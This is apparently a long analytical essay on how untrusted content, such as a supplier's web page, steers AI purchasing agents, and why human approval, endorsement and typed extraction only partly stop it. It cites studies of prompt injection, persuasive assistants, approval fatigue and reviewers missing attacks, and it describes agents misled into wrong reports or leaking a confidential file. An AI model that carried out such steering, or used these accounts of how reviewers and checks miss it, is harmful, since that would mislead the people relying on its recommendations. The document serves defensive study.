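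A rough calculation shows how much depends on this last assumption. Suppose a stranger's text takes hold in a share q of runs, and that the agent is then as persuasive as the assistant under open persuasion. Suppose also that it otherwise behaves like the assistant in chat placement. The share of people who choose the promoted product is then

(1 − q) × 26.8% + q × 61.2%

Hidden instructions changed between 15% and 29% of summaries in Verma and Yadav's study. If q were in that range, between 32% and 37% of people would choose the promoted product. That is 5 to 10 percentage points more than with chat placement, an increase much smaller than the headline figure but still valuable to a seller. This is only a rough estimate, because the calculation takes q from a different task and treats steering as all or nothing.

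The missing experiment would give people a real choice among suppliers, one of which is worse by criteria that the participants know. Half of the participants would read the suppliers' pages themselves. The other half would get a comparison from an agent with neutral instructions. Within each half, a random selection would get a version in which the worse supplier's page contains the steering text. Let r₀ and r₁ be the shares of unaided readers who choose this supplier without and with the text, and a₀ and a₁ the corresponding shares among people who use the agent. The influence that the agent adds is

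(a₁ − a₀) − (r₁ − r₀)

A positive result would mean that the agent amplifies the supplier's influence on people, and a negative result would mean that the agent protects them from that influence. Existing experiments measure only parts of this expression.

### People read persuasive pages anyway

The second bracket matters because of a serious objection to the whole concern. Companies wrote persuasive pages long before agents could read them, and if the manager had opened B's page, its sales pitch would have worked on the manager directly. The agent may only pass on that influence, in which case the expression above is zero and the agent adds no harm.

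Ordinary placement in search results had little effect on participants, while a persuasive assistant swayed a large share of them. But the search page showed the catalogue's usual descriptions, and no group read one-sided descriptions without an assistant. Part of the difference may therefore come from the persuasive text rather than the assistant.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) compared slanted text with slanted conversation among 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Some read cards that favoured one side of a question, while others discussed the same question with Gemini 3 Pro, which was instructed to argue for one side. The conversations changed beliefs more than the cards did on public policy and on a choice between two investment funds. They also had more effect on some actions, such as signing a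 petition or investing part of a bonus. The results were mixed on a choice between two food supplements. The model won more people over from the other supplement when it was instructed to use manipulative techniques. Without that instruction, it was less effective than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports similar results for politics. A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. After a month, between 36% and 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained.

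These comparisons concern conversation, but the manager only reads a recommendation. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested a situation closer to the manager's in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. They showed 2,004 people a page of search results on a disputed health topic, such as raw milk or fluoride in drinking water. Each page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones. Some participants also saw an AI summary of these results that covered only the benefits or only the harms. All the information in the summary also appeared in the results below it.

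The one-sided summary moved attitudes towards its slant by about 0.4 points on a six-point scale. The effect was modest, but it occurred even though everyone had the same balanced sources on the page and spent about the same time reading. Summaries of harms also changed what people intended to do, while summaries of benefits had no significant effect on intentions. The participants saw only headlines and snippets that they couldn't click, and the researchers chose the slant, so this too was steering by an operator.

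One way an agent can change a page's influence is by removing provenance, the record of which source each statement came from. A buyer who reads on a seller's own page that the seller offers the best value knows who is making the claim and can discount it. If the agent repeats the claim in its recommendation without naming the source, the claim looks like the result of a comparison.

The user may also trust the claim more because it comes from the assistant rather than a seller. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, summaries of benefits affected attitudes more among people who trusted AI more in general. For summaries of harms, trust made a difference to the effect on intentions and support for policies, but not on attitudes.

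Finally, the agent can tailor its pitch to the user, whereas B's page is the same for every visitor. The agent may know, for example, about last month's late delivery. How much this adds is uncertain. Personal links predicted sponsored choices in the book experiment, but Akbulut and colleagues say earlier experiments on personalised persuasion conflict, with large effects in some and small effects in others.

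### When an agent weakens persuasion

The same changes can work in the buyer's favour. An agent that reads three sales pages and returns a table of prices and warranties has removed most of the sales talk. In chat placement, the assistant could see which books were sponsored but was instructed to ignore this, and its wording favoured neither sponsored nor other books. A faithful agent could likewise describe B in neutral terms, whereas an unaided reader would read the original pitch.

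Whether agents increase or reduce influence overall depends on how often someone steers them. Suppose B's page would win an extra 5 in every 100 people who read it themselves, and that an agent removes this effect unless the page steers it. If a steered agent adds 34.4 points, as in the book experiment, the agent reduces influence overall as long as fewer than about 15% of runs are steered (5 ÷ 34.4). The 5 is invented, but the calculation shows that an agent can be steered occasionally and still be an improvement. This result is less reassuring if attackers can choose which decisions to target.

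Hidden persuasion can also have very little effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely opinions vary. One openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study moved another group by 0.36, about ten times as much.

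One reason was that the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. But even among people who did receive the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068. A passing remark seems to persuade much less than a sustained discussion. The group also rated its chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

A supplier comparison gives the seller more opportunity, because the user has asked about the thing the seller wants to influence. A smaller test in the same study was closer to this situation. Paid participants discussed social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a favourable picture and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and the effect was 0.101 three weeks later. Velez and colleagues again slanted the chatbot themselves. They note that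 a chatbot drawing on biased sources could have larger effects, but they did not test this.

The book results also may not apply to experts' decisions. Choosing the wrong novel wastes a few dollars and an evening, while a purchasing manager has a budget to defend and has probably bought furniture before. In the search experiment, summaries of benefits had less effect on people who knew the topic well, but summaries of harms changed attitudes regardless of familiarity. Results also differed between supplements and investment funds, which suggests that no single rate applies to every field. Salvi and colleagues leave open whether their results hold for expensive purchases.

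People are also easy to persuade about books because the choice is a matter of taste. If the assistant praises one good novel over another, the reader can't look up the right answer. With the chairs, the manager could find the right answer under the company's criteria by opening the three pages and comparing the prices.

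## What human approval does with untrusted influence

Few approval processes require the manager to open the three pages. The manager usually gets a recommendation and a proposed order, and answers yes or no. The argument that gating is enough requires a verdict that doesn't depend on the untrusted content, so when a person gives the verdict, the argument depends on how people actually approve things. An approval can also affect more than the one order, because people and software treat an approved result differently afterwards.

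### When an approval launders influence

Once the manager approves the order from B, it becomes the company's own decision. The finance department pays the invoice without asking how B won, and the purchasing records list B as a supplier that a manager chose. If the agent consults those records next year, it will treat them as internal data, although B is in them only because of what B wrote on its page. Laundered influence is outside influence that, as in this case, no longer counts as untrusted because a person has approved its result.

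An approval launders influence when three conditions hold:

1. Untrusted content changed the result. With the same prices and warranties but without the skewing text, the agent would have recommended A.
2. People or software treat the result as trusted because somebody approved it.
3. The approver did not examine the influence, for example by looking at the original pages.

An approval can be mistaken without any untrusted influence, for example if the manager misreads €42,000 as €24,000. Influence can also be laundered through a decision that isn't wrong. If B's text had tipped the choice between two equally good suppliers, the company would have lost nothing, but it would still have recorded B's wish as its own judgement.

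If untrusted content has influenced an agent's request, a tired reviewer who approves it without reading makes that influence look legitimate. So does a rested manager who studies the agent's recommendation for an hour but never checks what it was based on.

An informed approval is different because it does not meet the third condition. Suppose the manager opens the pages, sees that A is cheaper and that B's page skews the comparison, and orders from B anyway because A can't deliver before the new office opens. B still gets the order, but the manager's reason did not come from B's text.

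Software can have a similar effect without a person involved. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) describes what Romanchuk and Bondar call semantic laundering, in which a weakly supported claim becomes acceptable once it passes through an interface that other software trusts. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) argues that an approval must apply to exactly the operation that runs.

### Endorsement in a programming language

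The manager's approval corresponds formally to endorsement, a decision to treat untrusted data as trusted from then on. Askarov and Myers explain in *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (2011) that strict noninterference is too inflexible for realistic programs, so languages with security labels added endorsement to relax it.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, give an exact definition for agents. Their LLMbda calculus is a small programming language whose programs can hold conversations with a model and run code that the model writes. Every value carries a label, which can be written as a pair (i, s), with i for integrity and s for confidentiality. The instruction "endorse" takes a value and a new integrity level i′. If the program runs the instruction in a context with the label (i_c, s_c), then

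value v with label (i, s) becomes value v with label (i_c ⊔ i′, s_c ⊔ s)

In a trusted context, endorsing the supplier's name with i′ = T changes its integrity label from U to T. This affects only the results of later checks, not the value. An endorsed "B" still reflects whatever made it "B" rather than "A".

The confidentiality guarantee still holds when a program uses endorsement, so endorsement can't make the company's internal budget public. Garby and colleagues proved this for every program in the language and had a computer check the proof. Whatever text an attacker supplies and whatever the program endorses, secrets do not flow into public outputs, apart from what someone might infer from whether the program finishes. Garby and colleagues offer no matching guarantee for integrity, because the endorsement instruction is meant to weaken it.

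No person is involved in the paper's own example. A quarantined model sorts an email into one of a few fixed categories, and the program endorses the category so that it can appear in the subject line of a reply. The email's author can influence which category the model picks but can't put any other text in the subject line.

Endorsement seems to make agents more useful, too. Garby and colleagues tested an agent on the banking tasks in AgentDojo. Using the model Qwen3.7-plus, the agent completed 36 of 48 runs with endorsement and 30 without. Using MiMo-v2.5, it completed 31 with endorsement and 26 without. The test covered only 16 tasks with three runs each, so the gain could be due to chance.

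If a program decides to endorse something because of what it read on B's page, the context label in the rule is U. The result is then U ⊔ T = U, so the endorsement changes nothing. If the manager were treated as part of the program, the same would happen to the order. The manager approves it because of a recommendation labeled U, so the approval would also be labeled U and the order would remain untrusted. Approval systems label the order trusted only because they assume that the person is a trusted source, whatever that person has just read.

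### One email with ten tasks

Kolluri and colleagues apply this assumption in PRUDENTIA, an agent they built on FIDES to reduce human interventions. When the planner needs to read a variable that hides untrusted content, it can first ask the user to endorse the content. If the user agrees, the software changes the label from U to T, and the planner can read the content without making its own context untrusted. The planner can also open the variable without asking, which makes sense if no consequential action will follow.

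Their example is a harmless email with a list of ten things to do, each of which needs a consequential action.

| | Agent reads the email without endorsement | User endorses the email first |
|---|---|---|
| Label of the planner's context | untrusted | trusted |
| Endorsements | 0 | 1 |
| Approvals of single actions | 10 | 0 |
| Times the user has to decide | 10 | 1 |

Endorsing the text does reduce the number of approval prompts, but it requires the user to judge a text rather than an operation the agent is about to carry out. The agent will later work out ten operations from that text, and the user has seen none of them.

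Suppose the seventh item on the list would do harm. The user has one chance to catch it, either at the seventh prompt or while reading the email. Endorsement is safer if someone reading the email for the first time is more likely to catch the item than someone who has just approved six actions. That seems likely for a short, plainly worded list, but less likely when the harm depends on how the agent will interpret the item.

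The chair purchase is a harder case than the email. Suppose PRUDENTIA asks the manager to endorse the three suppliers' pages. The manager checks that the companies are real and the prices are correct, and agrees. The agent then compares the pages in a trusted context, picks B and places the order. Even the strict version of the trusted-action policy allows this because the supplier's name is now labeled T, so the order goes out without anyone seeing it or asking the manager whether to buy from B.

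Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left out the equivalent for secrets, a blanket permission to release private data. They argue that whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, so a person should judge each call. The same argument could apply to endorsement. B's page is a reasonable source for the price of B's chairs but a poor one for the weaknesses of A's, yet a single label covers the whole page.

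*PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting agents' memory, makes weaker claims about what endorsement achieves. It keeps a model's summaries untrusted, so only endorsement, not summarising, can give a text more authority. But its rules don't make endorsed content harmless, and an honest endorser can still approve poisoned data by mistake.

### The perfect approver

To compare agents, Kolluri and colleagues count how often each one needs a person. Let τ_i be the sequence of tool calls an agent makes for task i, and let v(τ_i) be the number of those calls that fail the security policy. Then

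human load = sum of v(τ_i) over all tasks the agent completes

With o3-mini on AgentDojo, the load was 48.2 for an ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action and 18.8 for FIDES. The ordinary agent completed 24.3% of tasks without any human intervention, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for PRUDENTIA.

The researchers count these interventions on harmless runs, "assuming that a human would approve them". When they state that no attack succeeds, they also assume that a person would review and stop any consequential call that came from an injection. Together, the two assumptions describe a reviewer who always makes the right decision.

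That is acceptable for counting interruptions, which is what the metric is for. But the metric doesn't measure how often a real person approves a steered request, how often they refuse a good one, or whether either rate improves when there are fewer requests. It also doesn't measure how hard each decision is, so an agent that replaces ten easy questions with one difficult question would be recorded as cutting its load by 90%. Kolluri and colleagues note that attackers could manipulate what a person sees in a prompt. They suggest showing the labels and the origin of the data, but leave the design of such prompts to future work.

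The evaluation in *Approve What, Exactly?* also has no human participants, but it simulates some fallible approvers. One approves without reading 30% of the time, one becomes more likely to approve as the prompts accumulate, and one relies on the agent's own description. Another compares every detail correctly, and the paper treats it as an upper bound because no person is that accurate.

### Whether people notice a misled agent

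In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) built HAT-Lab, a simulated workplace where people complete tasks with an agent's help, and recruited 303 participants online. Most used AI often, and 39% worked in IT or other technical jobs. Each completed three of nine scenarios, and in every scenario an attack had corrupted the agent's work.

Two of the scenarios closely resemble the chair purchase. In one, participants worked with an agent to choose the best job candidate, and one applicant's CV had skewed the agent's ranking. In the other, they worked with an agent to choose a means of transport, and the agent overstated the price charged by one company's competitor.

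Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning: a notice at the start, a reminder beside every answer, or an alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output was suspicious. Afterwards they said whether anything in the output had seemed unusual or questionable.

| Warning | People in the results tables | Noticed something | Technical professionals | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice at the start | 183 | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
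| Reminder beside each answer | 60 | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Interrupting alert | 60 | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Most attacks went unnoticed even with the strongest warning, but the exact figures are uncertain because the reported group sizes conflict. Li and colleagues write that random assignment produced balanced groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, while their results tables list 183, 60 and 60. Their overall rate of 14.1% matches the sizes in the tables, whereas balanced groups would give 17.8%. If the groups really were so unequal, assignment may not have been simply random, and the comparison between warnings is weaker than it looks.

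The rates also seem to be percentages of tasks, not of people, although the paper's wording refers to participants. Another table counts 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having perceived an attack. Someone who noticed only one of three attacks would presumably be counted among them despite missing the other two.

More seriously, every scenario contained an attack, so the study could not measure false alarms, or how often participants would have reported something odd in honest work. "Unsure" also counted as noticing, so a warning that made people vaguely suspicious of everything would have raised the rates in the table without helping them tell a steered ranking from a fair one.

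A stricter measure is whether people could describe what had gone wrong. Li and colleagues report that only 2.7% could, but this figure appears to be for the group with the weakest warning. For the group with the interrupting alert, it appears to be 17.2%, so the alert probably helped some people find the actual problem. But the alert appeared when the output was suspicious, which a real product would first have to detect.

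Technical professionals noticed a problem slightly less often than other participants under every warning. In a task where the agent recommended a malicious software package, none of them noticed, against 8.1% of the others. Li and colleagues suggest that experts check the quality of the result and take the process behind it for granted. The overall differences are only three to four percentage points in small groups, so they could easily be chance, but technical knowledge gave no visible protection. As the researchers point out, it is unknown whether the same holds for experienced buyers, doctors or recruiters.

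The alert worked much better in some tasks than in others.

| Task | Notice at the start | Interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|
| Writing cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Searching the web | 9.8% | 50% |
| Choosing transport | 7.9% | 15% |
| Answering email | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute this to how much work it takes to check. A person can see an odd spelling in a cover letter if they look for it, but to discover that the agent has overstated a competitor's price, they have to look the price up elsewhere. The manager has the same problem with the chairs.

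Among people who missed the attacks, those who had seen the reminder or the alert often reported a larger increase in trust than those who had only seen the notice. One participant said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". People who don't find the problem can take a warning as proof that the system is well guarded.

### What people approve when they see more

HAT-Lab measured whether people noticed anything wrong, which doesn't determine whether they approve or refuse a request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured approvals directly, including approvals of harmless requests. Its 80 volunteers made 12 decisions each, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions.

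In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A vendor's note misleads the agent into building the report from the raw invoices, and the agent then asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all fine, but the request is wrong because of what happened several steps earlier.

Hossain and colleagues compared four ways of presenting such requests, with 20 people for each.

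| What the reviewer saw | Approved harmful requests | Approved harmless requests | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instruction and a log of all steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People who saw more evidence approved far fewer harmful requests and only slightly fewer harmless ones, so they had not simply become more suspicious of every request. It is less clear whether organising the evidence around the consequence helps. After adjustment, the approval rate for harmful requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with evidence organised this way, with a plausible range from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The participants were unpaid, the researchers had not registered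 their analysis in advance, and half of all requests were harmful, a far higher share than an office would normally see.

The evidence helped partly because separate software, rather than the agent, recorded which tools the agent called and which files went into which others. The reviewer could compare that record with an explicit instruction, "summary totals only", and see the conflict.

A record of the chair purchase would contain no such conflict, and it would look the same if B had won a fair comparison. Hossain and colleagues also warn that a statement of consequences gives people one more thing to trust, and a confident but wrong one could mislead them. In a separate test, their software correctly flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and could not decide on six.

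### Too many requests to read

People who approve dozens of actions a day gradually stop reading them, which security researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most prompts concern harmless commands. So Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the prompt appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

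Anthropic published these numbers to promote an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had nothing of their own to lose. Still, the decline within a session is consistent with fatigue. More surprisingly, more than four in five people approved a dangerous command while they were still fresh, perhaps because years of clicking through dialog boxes had taught them to.

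Reports from practice support this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking, typically to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the approval prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect only habit, fatigue or the need to keep a project moving, rather than growing trust.

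All of this is a good reason to ask people for approval less often. Information-flow control does that by letting software decide the cases it can. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes another way, in which systems ask for one decision on a whole plan instead of approval at each step. Anthropic's users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that people do read them, though many of those rejections may be about how to do the work rather than safety.

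For the chairs, such a plan would be to read three pages, compare them by price and then warranty, and order from the best. If the manager approves it before the agent opens B's page, B can't have influenced the approval. But the agent chooses where to order only after reading the pages, and B's text influences that choice.

### One request with a steered account

Suppose now that the company fixes the workload completely. The manager gets one request a day and has an hour for it. Let r be the probability that an approver properly reads a request, and s the probability that reading it reveals what is wrong. The approver then catches the problem with probability

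r × s

For a clearly dangerous command, s should be high, so the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment probably reflects mainly a low r. If s is 0.9, raising r from 0.15 to 1 raises the share of problems caught from 13.5% to 90%. If the agent's account hides the problem so well that s is only 0.02, the same improvement raises it from 0.3% to 2%. (The values of s are invented.)

For the order from B, s can be close to zero. Suppose the agent's recommendation gives B's price and warranty, says both are within the usual range, and mentions A in one line as an alternative with uncertain delivery times. A faithful agent could write exactly the same text on a day when A really did have trouble delivering. Like the agent with the travel refund, a manager who knows nothing else about A has to give the same verdict in both cases, however carefully they read.

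| What the manager does | A dangerous command among 60 requests | The order from B |
|---|---|---|
| Approves without reading | misses it | misses it |
| Reads every request carefully | catches it | misses it |
| Opens the three suppliers' pages | has no need to | catches it |

Steering is sometimes less thorough. If the agent had listed all three prices and warranties and still recommended B, a careful manager would have seen that A was better on both. Careful reading helps to the extent that the agent's account includes the facts that matter, but an attacker, or a model with a skewed view of the suppliers, can easily leave them out.

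A tired manager who approves everything unread fully satisfies the premise that the approver judges independently of the untrusted content, because the answer is yes whatever B writes. But that approval doesn't depend on whether B is the best choice either, and the company needs a verdict that does, without being swayed by B's persuasion. A careful manager bases the verdict on the recommendation, which reflects both B's merits and B's persuasion, and has no way to separate them.

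Designers of automated approvers have taken precautions against this. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the approving model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but none of the agent's prose, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. This works when the danger is visible in the command itself. But under the same rule, the manager would see only the request for a comparison and an order for 200 chairs from B, and couldn't tell from these whether B was the right choice.

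### What a human approver adds

Human approval is still useful. Kolluri and colleagues point out that their policies can replace people only as a defence against attacks, because an agent may also misunderstand a task or invent a fact without any attacker. Often, only a person who knows what the company wanted can object then.

An approver's most valuable resource is knowledge that did not come through the agent. A manager who paid €175 for similar chairs last year will wonder about a price of €210, and B can't edit that memory. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes the same kind of check in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on the movements of fruit flies. The lead researcher first looks at a plot of the left and right leg positions, because a walking fly's legs alternate. If the two lines don't alternate, the researcher can tell at a glance, without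 using the agent's explanation, that something went wrong earlier.

Such a check works only if the approver has the right knowledge and looks at the right thing. In another task at the same laboratory, an agent had to average the speeds of a group of flies. It used one fly's speed instead, and by chance the answer fell within the permitted margin, so an approver who saw only the result would have accepted it. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had arrived at the number.

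Approval also makes someone answerable. If a manager approves the order, the company knows whom to ask when the chairs turn out to be overpriced, and the manager has a reason to be careful beforehand. But Passi and Singh list four things that effective oversight needs: knowledge of the system, a view of what it does, control over it, and the ability to step in before harm is done. In the systems they observed, builders mostly provided the ability to step in, and some control, because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work. They warn that a person in that position may become a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for a failure they had no means to prevent. The manager who approved B fits this description unless the company also expects managers to open the sources and gives them time to do so.

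Finally, a person can refuse, which is useful even when they do it imperfectly. Reviewers in the study by Hossain and colleagues refused 45% of the harmful requests with only a short description to go on. Wang and colleagues' simulated users also refused configurations that didn't fit their requirements. An attacker who has to get past such a person can still sell the company overpriced chairs, but will find it much harder to sell it something it doesn't need.

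The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) recommends that rules on human oversight require a demonstrated ability to override the system, not just a reviewer's presence. A company could test its managers for that ability much as Anthropic tested its paid participants. It could occasionally send a manager a recommendation it knows to be steered, mix in honest ones to count needless refusals, and record which ones the manager approves.

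## Measures aimed at the influence itself

A company can test its managers with steered recommendations to learn how often they approve them, but this doesn't make the agent's recommendations harder to steer. Other measures limit how much untrusted text can influence a recommendation, or help the person reading it see that influence. They work best on facts that somebody can specify in advance and check.

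### Typed extraction

Typed extraction restricts what a quarantined model, which has no access to tools, may pass to the planner. The planner specifies the type of answer it will accept, such as a number, a date or one of k options. Ordinary software rejects any other type, so a paragraph of persuasion can't reach the planner. The yes-or-no answers in FIDES are the simplest case. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) uses a longer list of types in SA-CUA, an agent that looks at a computer screen and operates the mouse and keyboard. The list includes dates, whole numbers, email addresses and names of software packages, but not free text.

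An answer with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits of information, which is its capacity.

| Answer | Possible values | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of three suppliers | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| One of eight options | 8 | 3 bits |
| A day of the year | 365 | 8.5 bits |
| A price from €0.00 to €999.99 | 100,000 | 16.6 bits |
| 200 characters from a set of 64 | 64²⁰⁰ | 1,200 bits |

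Low capacity prevents an attacker from pursuing most aims unrelated to the task. For example, a yes-or-no answer cannot contain the address to which an attacker wants a file sent.

But few bits can still do a lot of harm, because the harm depends on what the agent does with the answer. Suppose the planner takes action a_m after receiving answer m, and L(a_m) is the resulting loss. An attacker who controls the answer can then cause a loss of

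max L(a_m), taken over all permitted answers m

This maximum can be large even with only two answers. The single bit that selects A or B costs the company €6,000 on an order for 200 chairs and €600,000 on an order for 20,000. Seip and colleagues likewise argue that one bit can be enough to make the planner take a course of action that serves the attacker.

Choosing the design with the lower capacity can even mean choosing the less safe one. Suppose one quarantined model reads all three suppliers' pages and returns the name of the winner. That answer carries only 1.6 bits, but B's text can determine all of it. Suppose instead that a separate isolated model reads each page and returns that supplier's price and warranty, and a few lines of ordinary code sort the suppliers by price and then by warranty. With warranties from 0 to 10 years, this design lets through about 20 bits per supplier, or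 60 in total. Yet it is much safer, because B's page can affect only B's two numbers. The output has no field for doubts about A's delivery times or praise for B's lumbar support. If each model reads its page correctly, the recommendation depends only on the prices and warranties in the pages, as the employee wanted.

The numbers remain a weak point. B's text could lead the model to report €170 when the page says €210, or B could advertise a false price, and a wrong price has the same type as a right one. Seip and colleagues built 78 tasks in which the attacker replaces something the task needs, such as a colleague's email address, with another value of the same type. In a version of their agent whose planner received typed answers without any further check, 3.8% of these attacks succeeded. That rate is low, but the agent achieved neither the user's goal nor the attacker's in about half of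 the tasks, so some attacks may have failed only because the agent got stuck.

### Robust endorsement

The full version of SA-CUA checks a value before the planner may read it or use it in a consequential action. This is endorsement without a person's approval. The check has three steps:

1. A component that has not seen the value works out what it should be, using only trusted sources. The result can be a single value, a short list or a pattern.
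2. Ordinary software compares the value with this expectation. No model judges whether they match.
3. If they match, the software relabels the value as trusted. Otherwise the value stays hidden from the planner.

In one example, a user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and the agent finds the name "termcolor" in a forum post. A model that has not seen the post answers the same question from its own knowledge. If its answer is also "termcolor", the agent may install the package. Showing that model the name and asking whether it looks right would be less safe, because an attacker could write a "name" that persuades it too.

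The software derives a set of acceptable values from trusted information alone, and endorses a value from the untrusted page only if it is in that set. An attacker can choose the value on the page but can't change the set. If the set contains only one value, the attacker can make the check fail but can't get a different value accepted. This is an advantage over the manager's approval, which depends on a recommendation that B has influenced.

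The protection depends on how narrow E is, though. If the company checks the winner's name against its list of approved suppliers, then E = {A, B, C}, and B passes. The check would keep out an invented company but not the wrong choice among real ones. A pattern can be weaker still, since SA-CUA can accept any version number that has the right form.

Seip and colleagues compared SA-CUA with an unprotected agent and with CaMeL-CUA, an earlier protected agent that writes its whole plan before it sees the screen. The table shows the results with the model Qwen3.8-27B as planner. No attack succeeded against either protected agent.

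| Tasks | Attacks that succeeded, unprotected | Completed, unprotected | Completed, CaMeL-CUA | Completed, SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 attacks the agent can ignore | 4.8% | 81.7% | 61.1% | 88.9% |
| 65 attacks mixed with instructions the agent needs | 46.2% | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
| 78 attacks that replace a value the agent needs | 43.6% | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
| 36 harmless desktop tasks | – | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
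| 99 harmless web tasks | – | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

On the tasks with attacks, SA-CUA did almost as well as the unprotected agent or better, but it completed only a little more than half as many harmless tasks. The harmless tasks are probably the better guide to ordinary work. The researchers made sure that the agent could derive the correct value in the substitution tasks from a trusted source, but several of the harmless tasks, which came from other benchmarks, require the agent to act on information it cannot verify.

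The checks also increase token use. With GPT-5.6-Luna as planner, SA-CUA used 7.5 times as many tokens per successful task as the unprotected agent, or the equivalent of 4.2 times with discounts for repeated text. A strong model may need such checks less often. Seip and colleagues gave ten of their hardest attacks to Claude Opus 5 with its standard safeguards, and it resisted all ten while completing every task. Claude Sonnet 5 sent a confidential sales report to an impostor in two of the ten. Because the ten attacks were fixed, the test can't show how Opus would do against someone who keeps revising them. The endorsement check doesn't depend on how convincing the attack is.

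Some requests provide nothing to check the agent's actions against. If the user says "follow the instructions on screen", the untrusted page defines the whole task, so SA-CUA asks for a more specific request. Seip and colleagues also give the example of finding and buying a laptop that meets some condition, when only the seller's description shows whether it does. The chair purchase raises much the same problem. The company could check A's price against a trusted price list, but if it had trusted, current lists for all three suppliers, it wouldn't need to read their pages.

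Like FIDES, SA-CUA applies its policies only to actions, so it may include an unendorsed value in its answer to the user. It would not order from B based on B's page, but it could tell the manager that B is best.

### Answering again without the source

Another approach is to see whether the agent needs the untrusted text at all. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, developed a method for this, which Costa and colleagues say FIDES could accommodate. Let C be all the documents the agent has retrieved and C_T the trusted ones among them. The model first writes an answer y using all of C. The software then measures how well the model predicts the same answer from C_T alone. Its score U is the negative of perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model. If

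U(y | C) − U(y | C_T) ≤ λ

for some chosen tolerance λ, the untrusted documents seem to have been unnecessary. The system then discards y, has the model write a new answer from C_T alone, and labels this answer trusted.

Discarding the first answer makes the method safe even when the measurement is wrong. If the software wrongly classifies a hostile page as unimportant, the new answer still comes from a model that has not read that page. An attacker can only stop the label from improving, for example by adding distracting material that makes the comparison fail.

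Siddiqui and colleagues tested this on 40 short conversations with an agent, using two Llama-2 models from 2023. The trusted documents were sufficient in 20 of the conversations, and the method recognised this in 17 of them with the smaller model and 19 with the larger. On news articles, it found 57% of the possible improvements with the smaller model and 39% with the larger. With only two labels, the method adds little computation, because the system has to score one answer and write another. If every document has its own label, the number of combinations can double with each document, reaching 16,384 with 14 documents.

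The method also treats a claim as trusted once a trusted source repeats it. Siddiqui and colleagues see this as a convenient way to endorse information, for example when a university's IT department confirms a command from an online forum. But if a coworker copies B's comparison table into an internal guide without checking it, the table also becomes trusted, even though B can still influence the agent through it.

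For the chairs, C_T contains no supplier's page, so the agent has no trusted answer to fall back on. Removing only B's page doesn't help either, because an agent that knows nothing about B can't recommend it even when B is the best choice. A more useful comparison keeps the relevant facts and removes everything else. The agent makes one recommendation from the full pages and another from only the six extracted prices and warranties. If it repeatedly recommends B from the full pages and A from the six numbers, something other than price and warranty probably changed the result.

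Such a difference is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove manipulation. The full pages may say that A can't deliver until next year, which the manager would want to know.

Removing a source also reveals little when another source contains the same claim. If B's claim also appears on a review site, the answer may stay the same without B's page, even though B wrote both texts. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in real programs that call language models. When content was duplicated, removing one input at a time had an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.69 for identifying the inputs an answer used, where 0.5 is chance.

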